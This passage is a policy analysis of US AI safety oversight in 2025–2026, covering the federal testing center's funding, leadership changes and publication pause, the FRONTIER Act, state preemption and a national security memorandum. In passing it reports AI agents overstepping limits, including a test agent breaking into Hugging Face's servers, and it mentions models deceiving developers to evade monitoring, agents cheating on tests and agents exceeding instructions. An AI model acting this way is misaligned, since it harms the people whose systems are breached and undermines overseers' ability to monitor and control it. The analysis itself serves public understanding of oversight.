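Suppliers also need an agreed standard for good screening. The Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act would have NIST help develop one. The House Science Committee passed the act in 2024 and again in 2025, which shows steady interest, but in January 2026 it was still a bill and placed no new obligation on researchers ordering DNA.

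### A safety agenda or a list of wishes

*Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, by Brad Carson's group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), places the call for work on interpretability, control and robustness "at the heart" of the plan and praises policies that "increase oversight and mitigate risks from AI systems". Some people in the AI safety community were hopeful about what followed. Those who posted Marge's letter on LessWrong, a forum where many in that community write, called AI Forge "a crucial step" towards getting alignment research into government and military use.

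Five days after the plan came out, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), from the conservative think tank AEI, took nearly the opposite view. It listed interpretability first among the "high-stakes gaps" that might need "more proactive federal involvement". The complaint is odd, since the plan has a heading on interpretability, but it makes sense if a research program and a hackathon seemed too little for so large a problem.

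ARI was right about the substance. DARPA asked universities to find out why agents pursue the wrong goals and how to notice in time, when it could have limited its list to jamming and forged images. That is AI safety research, whatever the program is called. DARPA's request is also more specific than Biden's order, which named the evasion of human control as a danger but provided no money to study it.

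AEI's doubts and CSET's caution have held up better on money and speed. The White House said advanced AI was hard to trust with people's lives because it was poorly understood. Thirteen months later, the program meant to address this had no active projects, while developers had released several generations of models. A few projects at $1.5 million each would be small next to what the leading companies can spend on the same questions, though university teams could still make a difference if they get proper access to frontier models.

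The government also went further than the testing the plan had proposed. The plan called for CAISI to evaluate models "in partnership with frontier AI developers" and did not suggest that officials should hold back a release. By the summer of 2026, Lutnick had used export controls against Anthropic, and the White House had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. Whitford and Dress (2026), in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan*, judged that the plan's emphasis on national security had been prescient, but that the White House's response to security flaws had "veered" from the plan and made the market uncertain. No comparable emergency added urgency to the research items. Officials can restrict a model quickly, but learning why it behaves as it does takes years of steady funding, and that research has the least visible funding of any part of the plan.

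## Do the testers have the money, independence and openness to matter?

CAISI received $10 million for fiscal year 2026, the same as in the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Over that time, the center's work grew to include more developers, the leading Chinese models and a role in the June order. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, put the center's allocation at about one-eighth of the British institute's budget.

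### What $10 million buys

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants the center to grow, says the center had an extra $10 million, loaned by a federal technology fund and spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026. That would bring the center's working budget to about $15 million a year.

It is unclear how many people work at the American center, but its budget limits the number. IFP estimates that a technical specialist costs about $350,000 a year, including overhead. At that price, $10 million pays for 28 specialists and $15 million for 42, with nothing left for computing power. The better-established national institutes had 20 to 30 staff each in 2024, so the American center has probably not grown far beyond that.

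IFP also estimated that the center would need $84 million a year to do all the tasks that Lutnick and the AI Action Plan gave it, or $26 million for a limited version. With the smaller budget, the center could run basic tests but would have no staff to spare for DARPA's research program or for hackathons. This may help explain why some of the plan's smaller items have produced so little.

These estimates are rough. IFP consulted evaluation organizations, which tend to favor more evaluation, and applied one senior salary to the whole staff. CAISI had finished more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 with much less money than the supposed minimum. IFP also claims that the United States would spend $850 million if it matched Britain's share of government spending. That comparison is even weaker, because testing a model costs about the same in both countries.

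A small budget is more likely to limit how deeply the center can test a model than to prevent testing altogether. Developing the attack on ChatGPT Agent, for example, took persistence, which requires staff time. Lack of money can also make the center depend on the companies it examines. After the export controls of June 2026, Anthropic promised staff and computing power for joint testing. The offer is useful, but a tester that needs a developer's computers has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

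The administration's budget request for fiscal 2027 would raise the center's budget to $27 million and pay for 34 new positions in NIST's AI work, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a July hearing. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the center's new total at $28 million and shows that the same request would cut NIST as a whole by more than a quarter, even excluding the one-off projects that members of Congress had added the year before. The administration probably doesn't want to end model testing, since it chose it for one of the few increases. But the request was still before Congress in June, and ABC News reported in November that the center's allocation was $10 million.

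On June 25 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for Obernolte's bill to write the center into law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that it would authorize $20 million a year until fiscal 2032, less than the White House requested. Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate act. Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many technical experts the center could hire.

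Members were more willing to add work. According to the House Science Committee's record of the session, they approved amendments on interpretability research and on tracking AI systems that do AI research on their own. Both subjects are close to the core of AI safety, and the amendments would widen the center's mandate well beyond Lutnick's list. Without a larger budget, though, the staff would have to spend less time on testing to do this work.

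Commerce could give the center more money without waiting for Congress. IFP points out that NIST's leaders have discretion over about 70 percent of the agency's main research account, and that Commerce has a fund for one-off investments. Another few million dollars would make a large difference to such a small center, so its lack of money in 2026 is partly Lutnick's choice.

### Three leaders between April and July

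Kratsios told the House in July that it is hard to hire people who can test models, because they can easily earn more in the private sector. The ordinary federal pay scale in Washington topped out at about $195,000 in 2025, according to IFP. Kratsios wanted to bring testers into government for "tours of duty". Many of the best-qualified candidates will therefore have worked for an AI company and may expect to return to one.

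Collin Burns, whom the administration chose to run the center in April 2026, was such a candidate. He had worked at OpenAI and, most recently, at Anthropic. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that he left after four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials asked him to resign after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon.

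The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) gives a milder account, in which a Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had chosen someone else. The Daily Signal later wrote that Burns was still onboarding at the time, so he may never have fully taken up the post.

Someone who has just left a developer has a conflict of interest when testing its models. But the reported objection was only to Anthropic, although Burns had also worked at OpenAI. This suggests that the White House was thinking of its quarrel with Anthropic. Other qualified people may now wonder whether a former employer will fall out of favor.

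His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and later spent three years at MITRE, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). Commerce confirmed his resignation on July 20, after about three months in the job. An official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks. In April, however, Commerce had introduced Fall simply as "the next Director". OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face the day after his resignation became public.

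Commerce had still not named a permanent successor in early November. The acting director, Arvind Raman, is a former engineering dean who also heads NIST, a job he was sworn into on June 30. NIST's 2026 budget is about 185 times the center's, so he has much else to manage.

CAISI kept working through the leadership changes. It tested GPT-5.6 while Fall was in charge, and published its assessment of Kimi K3 three days after Commerce confirmed that he was leaving. The changes matter more when CAISI disagrees with the officials above it, because an acting director who is also trying to protect the rest of NIST from a large budget cut would find it hard to resist a White House instruction.

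### The instruction to stop publishing

On June 9, a week after Trump signed the order on frontier models, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, describes these as reports on the capabilities of leading models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the Journal story, which named National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials. The pause was to last while agencies put Trump's order into effect. It came amid concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI was expected to continue testing and to work with other agencies.

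Security may not have been the only motive. Some officials told the Journal that the order assigned work CAISI was already doing to a new group, and the paper described the order as a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Bessent. The White House replied that implementing Trump's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort", but did not explain why publication had to stop.

Before the instruction, the public could read the center's results on two American models from 2024, its three evaluations of Chinese models, and research posts on subjects such as how agents cheat in tests. Developers were already doing most of the reporting on newer American models, so the pause mainly removed the prospect of future independent reports on those models.

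Despite the pause, CAISI published its evaluations of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July, so officials had either exempted Chinese models or relaxed the instruction for a time. It seems to have published no evaluations since, and ABC News reported in November that the center had stopped publishing its research.

Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected in a June 26 letter to Cairncross and Kratsios, asking them to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible". He supported the NSA's role and accepted that the threats were serious, but argued that open findings help other researchers and that the DeepSeek reports had helped businesses avoid unsafe products. The title of *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) is worded more strongly than the request in the letter. His argument was about American competitiveness,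 so people with little interest in AI safety could also agree with it.

According to ABC News, Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. The White House did not respond to the agency's specific questions about the center. The stated reason for the pause had weakened by then, because a White House official had said on August 3 that the order's testing framework was final.

The pause also conflicts with the administration's budget request. In April, two months before the instruction, NIST requested extra money for the center, including $5 million for "research and publishing of evaluations of frontier models". The same $5 million was meant to promote AI that protects "free speech and American values", which is hard to reconcile with neutral testing.

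Cairncross's office has also kept the rules of the new review from the public. In September the administration reached an agreement with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, which had sued under the Freedom of Information Act. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the office later declined to hand over key documents about the framework. Publishing the rules would let outsiders judge whether the tests are sensible. Because the results are secret too, outsiders can't use them to infer anything about the rules.

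### Which findings could be published

Testers have good reasons to keep some results secret. A criminal can learn from a detailed report which model to use and how to get past its safeguards. Developers might also be less willing to hand over models with the safeguards removed if they expected every bad result to appear in the press.

Nobody outside the government can correct a mistake in a report they cannot read. Readers could qualify CAISI's headline about DeepSeek and Chinese government narratives only because CAISI published the underlying rates. When results are not published, a bank cannot use them to choose a model, and Congress has to decide how much to spend on tests without seeing what they achieve.

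Most of the danger comes from a few kinds of detail, which the center could leave out. The table sets out one way to do this.

| Finding | What an attacker could gain | Workable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Model, dates, length of the test and safeguards in place | Almost nothing | Publish when the developer releases the model |
| Overall scores for hacking ability | Some help in choosing a model | Publish the scores and keep the tasks private |
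| Time needed to find a jailbreak | Little without the prompts | Publish after the developer has had time to respond |
| A security flaw in a product | A ready-made attack | Publish after the repair |
| How often an agent exceeds its instructions | Little | Publish the rates and a few examples |
| Detailed answers about biological, chemical or nuclear weapons | Possibly a missing step | Publish a general judgment at most |

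Several of these rules have already worked. OpenAI described the flaws in ChatGPT Agent about two months after CAISI found them and the company fixed them. The Kimi K3 assessment gave hacking scores but no instructions for attacking Chrome. The British testers reported how quickly they broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, which warned customers without giving them the jailbreak.

Hacking scores are the most debatable of these because a very high one might encourage spies to steal that model's weights. But developers already disclose this information, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra, and a spy would have learned little more from a federal score.

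Open-weight models need a different rule for disclosing flaws, because waiting for a fix would mean never warning users. CAISI could describe the weakness in general terms and report how often an attack worked, as it did with DeepSeek, without publishing the attack.

If the center has results on agents that exceed their instructions, those would be the easiest to publish. They would help companies decide how much access to give an agent, and they would be of little use to criminals, who want a model to follow instructions. The center could also publish a short entry for each of its more than 40 evaluations, with only the details in the table's first row. That would show which companies' models it had examined and how long it had spent on them.

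Private evaluators fill part of the gap. Budd noted that leading developers regularly work with outside groups, and one of these, the company Irregular, tested GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability. But these groups depend on the developers for access, usually cannot use classified knowledge of weapons, and have no authority to act on what they find.

### Closer to the White House

In the autumn, the center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. A change in who supervises its staff could matter more than the new name.

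On October 12, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to the decisions on AI. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center about six months earlier. If that is right, Cairncross was already helping to run CAISI when he and others told it to stop publishing.

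ABC News, citing two anonymous former government officials, reported in November that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This broadly agrees with the October report, which cited different anonymous sources, so some such arrangement probably exists. The center is still formally part of NIST, and neither story establishes whether the three officials have moved or who now has to approve a finding.

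The testers could be more useful if they worked with Kratsios and Cairncross every day, because they could explain a result before anyone acted on it. Their advice seems to have counted for little when Lutnick restricted Fable 5. ABC News also reports the argument that a more prominent center might get more money. Kratsios's office could not provide much of it, since it has a budget of about $8 million and 33 positions. The White House would have to press Congress or Lutnick for the rest.

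Officials may want results that suit them. Critics told ABC News that the center's findings might be changed or played down to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in such institutions. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a result. But an official could also avoid bad news by delaying a report or not running a test, which would be hard to detect. Commerce's leaders held back the center's first results on DeepSeek R1 for months in 2025, so the center was not fully independent even before the White House became involved.

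Political pressure could also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Testers who report to a White House that has quarreled with Anthropic might find it easier to criticize Anthropic's models than those of a company the White House favors. If the center ran the same tests on every developer's models and published the scores, outsiders could look for bias in either direction.

Congress may also have more trouble obtaining the center's findings than an ordinary NIST report if those findings become part of Kratsios's confidential advice to the president. The Senate confirmed him as director of the science office, but he is also an assistant to the president, and the House Science Committee notes that this second role allows him to give such advice.

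## Which legal duties and which risks were dropped?

On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, Trump ended the requirement that developers of the largest models report to the government. No federal law requires an American developer to let CAISI test a model, or to tell the government that it is training a dangerous one. Most of the rules on how agencies use AI survived. Federal testers still look for hacking and weapons risks, but federal guidance has dropped most of its coverage of bias and misinformation, and it never firmly covered loss of control.

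### The reporting duty and its end

Biden had based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, and the Commerce Department first surveyed developers in early 2024. That September, its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to require regular reports.

Under the proposed rule, a company would have had to report to the bureau every quarter on any training run above 10²⁶ operations that was under way or planned for the next six months. Owners of very large computing clusters would also have had to report every quarter. The bureau would then have asked about safety test results, who held the model's weights and how they protected them. Commerce had not made the rule final when Biden left office, and after Trump revoked the order, the bureau had no instruction to finish it.

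The main loss was early warning of large training runs. CAISI tests existing models from companies that have agreed to testing. Officials would have learned from the quarterly reports that a developer was about to train a very large model, even if it had no testing agreement, as was the case with Meta for most of this period. But Biden did not ask companies to report accidents, so the reports would not have covered events such as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

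The duty was also open to legal challenge, because opponents could argue that Congress did not pass the Defense Production Act of 1950 to oversee AI. Trump did not replace it with anything that had a stronger legal basis. A later president could restore the duty by executive order if Congress keeps the relevant part of the act in force.

### Rules for the government's own AI

The White House budget office sets binding rules for agencies' use of AI outside national security systems. Biden's main rules were in memorandum M-24-10, issued in March 2024. Trump's budget office replaced it in April 2025 with M-25-21, which kept more of the old rules than one would expect from the administration's speeches.

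If the Social Security Administration wanted software to help decide disability claims, either memorandum would require it to test the software before using it, assess its likely effects, train staff, monitor the results and stop using it if it fell short. Both memoranda let officials waive some requirements. Biden's rules also required agencies to look for and reduce unequal results between groups, notify people when AI had contributed to a decision against them, and let people choose a human instead where practicable. Trump's rules keep human oversight and a way to appeal, but drop most of the specific duties on discrimination. They also moved the compliance deadline from December 2024 to April 2026.

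The administration accepted that an untested AI system can harm people and that agencies should have to check. But it did not apply that reasoning to the companies that build the models. The one notable new condition for suppliers concerns what their models say. In July 2025, Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral.

### Overriding the states

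In December 2025 Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. He also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws, except those on child safety, data centers and states' own use of AI.

Laws on catastrophic risk were not on that list, so Trump's order left California's SB 53 open to challenge. The state had just passed the law, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It was the closest thing to a replacement for the federal duty that Trump had ended.

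The White House sent Congress its recommendations, the National Policy Framework, in March 2026. The framework covered children, creators' rights, free speech and jobs, and advised against creating a new AI regulator. According to the Congressional Research Service, it also recommended that Congress, in consultation with industry, "establish plans to mitigate potential concerns" about advanced models. This at least acknowledges that advanced models might pose special dangers, but a plan does not oblige developers to do anything.

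A company cannot easily build a different model for each state. This is a good argument for replacing state duties with a single set of federal ones, but a much weaker argument for removing state duties while there are no federal duties.

### The FRONTIER Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed federal AI rules in exchange for a three-year ban on state regulation of AI development. Their 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, included reporting duties, mandatory outside audits, whistleblower protections and civil penalties, according to Samp, Tobey and colleagues in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*. It would also have written CAISI into law and directed it to develop voluntary guidelines on subjects including interpretability, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*.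 A safety group objected that the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

In July the two turned the part about advanced models into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It has three tiers of duties, and each tier includes the duties of the tiers below it. The table is based on the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026).

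| Tier | Which developers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model's abilities and risks; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly outside audit; report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
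| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending | Hire a licensed verifier to assess continuously whether the safeguards are adequate |

The computing threshold is the same as Biden's, but the duties go well beyond his because developers would have to publish much of the information and outsiders would check it. Each violation could cost a company up to $1 million a day. But no federal employee would have to test a model before its release, and developers would not need a license.

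The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced, relies heavily on verifiers hired by the developers. Like an accountant who wants to keep a client, a verifier would have a reason to overlook problems. The bill addresses this by requiring verifiers to prove their independence from the industry. A verifier would also lose its license if models it had assessed turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had warned of the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This gives verifiers a reason to report problems. But the standard they would apply is vague. Safeguards are "acceptable" if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and nobody has a reliable way to calculate either.

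Under the bill, the commerce secretary could also suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only on a fresh finding. The secretary would have to state the reasons for the order and the conditions for lifting it, report it to Congress and defend it in court. Anthropic had none of these protections when Lutnick restricted its models in June. The bill would make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But Lutnick had cited diversion to foreign military intelligence, so a future secretary might argue that export controls were still available on that ground.

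### Loss of control in the bill

The FRONTIER Act lists loss of control as a separate danger. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control, if a single incident could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. Its list of critical safety incidents is broader and includes any loss of control. It also includes cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count as a critical safety incident.

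If the act had been in force in July 2026, OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in, however much damage it did. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor, argued in the release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office that such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

The bill sets no minimum standard for the environments in which large developers test their models, though their frameworks would have to explain how they decide whether to use a model internally. The public report on a model's risks is due only when the developer makes the model available to others, when testing is largely over. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, another sponsor, wanted to add language on containment after the break-in and to hold a committee vote in September. Requiring developers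 to isolate test systems from the internet, for example, would address the July incident more directly than another report would.

The bill has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows its referral to two House committees on July 23 and no vote. Trahan published a summary of an updated version on November 19, with the full text to follow, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. It is unclear whether the new text will include Subramanyam's language. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce it.

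Brad Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which had welcomed CAISI's survival in 2025, gave the July version a mixed review. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI objected that whistleblowers would have no channel for reporting violations and that the bill would override state safeguards. The preemption is narrower than in the June draft. States could no longer add their own duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports, but they could still apply general laws, protect children and regulate how businesses use AI. California, New York and Illinois would lose some control over frontier developers, while people in the other 47 states would gain protections their legislatures have not passed.

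### Other proposals and what Congress has enacted

Some members of Congress want to make testing compulsory. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed requiring developers of advanced models to take part in an Energy Department evaluation program before deployment. The dangers listed in their bill include loss of control. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, which the Congressional Research Service gives as an example of mandatory evaluation before deployment, mainly addresses discrimination. Both bills would create duties that Biden's order did not contain, and neither has become law.

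In October 2026 Politico published Anthropic's own confidential bill, which the company had been circulating in Congress. The bill would not require outside evaluators to be licensed, and it would let the government block a model only after showing a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic's preference for a judge is understandable after the events of June, but a court case takes time, and the FRONTIER Act would let the secretary act first and defend the decision afterwards. Anthropic's bill, which safety advocates called weaker than the main bill before Congress, would also override some state laws, though the company promised to revise that wording.

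Another possibility is an industry body under government supervision, like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed this in July 2026. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests that cover dangerous cyber and biological capabilities and add deception. Submission would be voluntary at first and later a condition of selling in the United States. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* cites a Bloomberg report that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, developed with Treasury Secretary Bessent's involvement. The article, co-written by former senior AI officials from the NSA and NIST, supports the idea but raises the concern that companies would be funding their own examiners.

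Congress has found it easier to legislate for the military. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, signed in December 2025, required the Pentagon to set up a committee on much more capable future AI, including artificial general intelligence, and to develop a common way of assessing the models it uses. It also barred DeepSeek from defense systems. These legal duties fall only on the Defense Department and its suppliers.

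Civilian bills have moved more slowly. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on September 17 that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer of 2026 but none had reached the House floor. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate but saw no quick path to doing so. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged that the chance to act before the November elections had essentially passed. Trump's opposition made agreement harder, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

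### Which risks officials still look for

The table compares the federal treatment of each risk at the end of 2024 with its treatment two years later.

| Risk | End of 2024 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Tests of two models; reporting duty | More tests; sole basis of the June order's threshold |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Biology tests; reporting duty | Testing part of CAISI's mandate; no place in the June threshold |
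| Nuclear weapons | Tests by the Energy Department | A jointly developed filter in use at Anthropic |
| Hijacking of AI agents | Early research | Tests of American and Chinese systems |
| Discrimination | Guidance and rules for agencies | Most specific rules for agencies gone |
| Misinformation | Guidance | Ordered out of NIST's risk framework |
| Loss of control and deception | Part of Biden's definition of a dangerous model; no published tests | Research and military policy; no published tests of American models |

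The changes to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework mostly concern discrimination and misinformation. The original 2023 framework lists qualities of a trustworthy system, including safety, security, and fairness "with harmful bias managed". A companion guide from July 2024 applies the framework to generative AI and lists twelve risks, including weapons information, hacking, bias, and false information. It is unclear how much of the text NIST has changed.

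Some of the deleted work is useful even to people with no interest in diversity policy. Diagnostic software that works badly for older women is faulty, and guidance on measuring bias helps hospitals find the fault. Politicians disagree much more about what counts as misinformation, so the administration had a better case for removing NIST from that dispute, although CAISI's political tests of Chinese models weaken that case.

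The twelve risks in the 2024 guide do not include loss of control. Biden's order named that risk, but his officials had done little to act on that part of the order by the time he left office. Trump removed the definition that mentioned loss of control and the reporting duty tied to that definition. His officials later brought the subject back in the AI Action Plan's research items and in a memorandum on military AI.

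### Control over the government's own systems

Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on June 5, 2026, three days after his order on frontier models. The memorandum applies to the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies, and requires the AI they adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable".

Controllability means being able to monitor a system and its results and take corrective action. Steerability means being able to "shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues a given set of objectives. An alignment researcher could accept both as research goals. Trump told agencies to prioritize research on them, and gave the Pentagon, the NSA and the director of national intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI systems. This document is evidence that the administration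 does not consider loss of control a fantasy.

The memorandum uses "incident response" narrowly, to mean dealing with degraded performance, lost data or leaks. An agent that works well but breaks into someone else's server fits that description poorly, although an official might call the break-in a malfunction. The testing methods may also stay unpublished, and part of the policy is in a classified annex.

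Trump also required national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system they depend on, or materially change it without federal approval. Commanders have good reason to want this, since a supplier should not be able to switch off a weapon during a battle. But the rule also removes a safeguard, because a developer that discovers a model has begun to ignore instructions may have to wait for permission to repair the military's copy. Agencies must generally end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, which Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) highlights as a main point for contractors.

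The memorandum replaced one that Biden had issued in October 2024. Biden's version had told the AI Safety Institute to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models, and its accompanying guidance prohibited certain military and intelligence uses of AI. Trump rescinded both and gave officials 90 days to write a new policy, which should resemble the rules for civilian agencies where appropriate. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, dismissed the new text's promises on constitutional rights as "lip service". This criticism is too harsh on the technical requirements, but it is right that Trump removed the old limits before anyone had written the new ones.

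If the government demands controllable systems, the models everyone uses may improve too, because developers would rather build one good method of control than maintain a separate one for the Pentagon, and military contracts are large enough to influence what they build. Civilian users could benefit from better interpretability tools and reliable ways to stop an agent. Military demand is less likely to help with behavior that appears only in civilian products, such as a shopping agent that lies to a seller.

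### Whether existing law and voluntary work are enough

The administration tells people who want new duties that the government already has enough legal power and that companies are cooperating. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* found that the administration, after briefly considering licensing, had "little appetite to regulate". In September Trump asked companies for "tremendous self-policing" under their voluntary accord, but ABC News reported that his administration had not said how it would monitor the companies.

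This answer is partly right. Using a model to commit fraud or break into a bank is already a crime, and Trump's June order directed prosecutors to prioritize such cases. Voluntary testing found flaws in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI had missed. Rules written in 2024 might also have made companies spend time on risks that no longer mattered.

The July break-in is a harder case. The main federal hacking law punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorization. If an agent does this during a test and nobody at the company told it to, a prosecutor may struggle to prove that anyone had that intent. The victim could sue, but only after the damage is done and only if they know what happened. No federal AI rule required OpenAI to disclose the incident. To its credit, OpenAI did so anyway, and Anthropic and Meta later disclosed their own incidents. A smaller company close to bankruptcy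 might not have disclosed it.

The existing powers that officials used were also poorly suited to the task. Export controls, the strongest tool Lutnick had in June, restrict foreigners' access to a model, which has little to do with whether it escapes from a laboratory. The Super Intelligence Force that Trump announced in October has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

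Voluntary cooperation is weakest when a finding would harm a company most. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, companies grant testers access one release at a time, under nondisclosure agreements. A developer that suspects its best model sometimes deceives its staff can leave deception out of the next agreement. Companies have fewer reasons to hide a security flaw, because they can usually fix it quickly and take credit for the fix.

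In November the White House told the Associated Press that Trump had commissioned a report on AI risks from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Kratsios is a co-chair, and the members include executives of technology companies with large stakes in AI. The executives know the subject well and could get information that outsiders cannot, but any duty they recommended would apply to their own companies. It is unclear whether the report will cover loss of control. If it does, and the council finds that voluntary testing has missed something serious, Trump will find that conclusion harder to dismiss than the same one from the United Nations.
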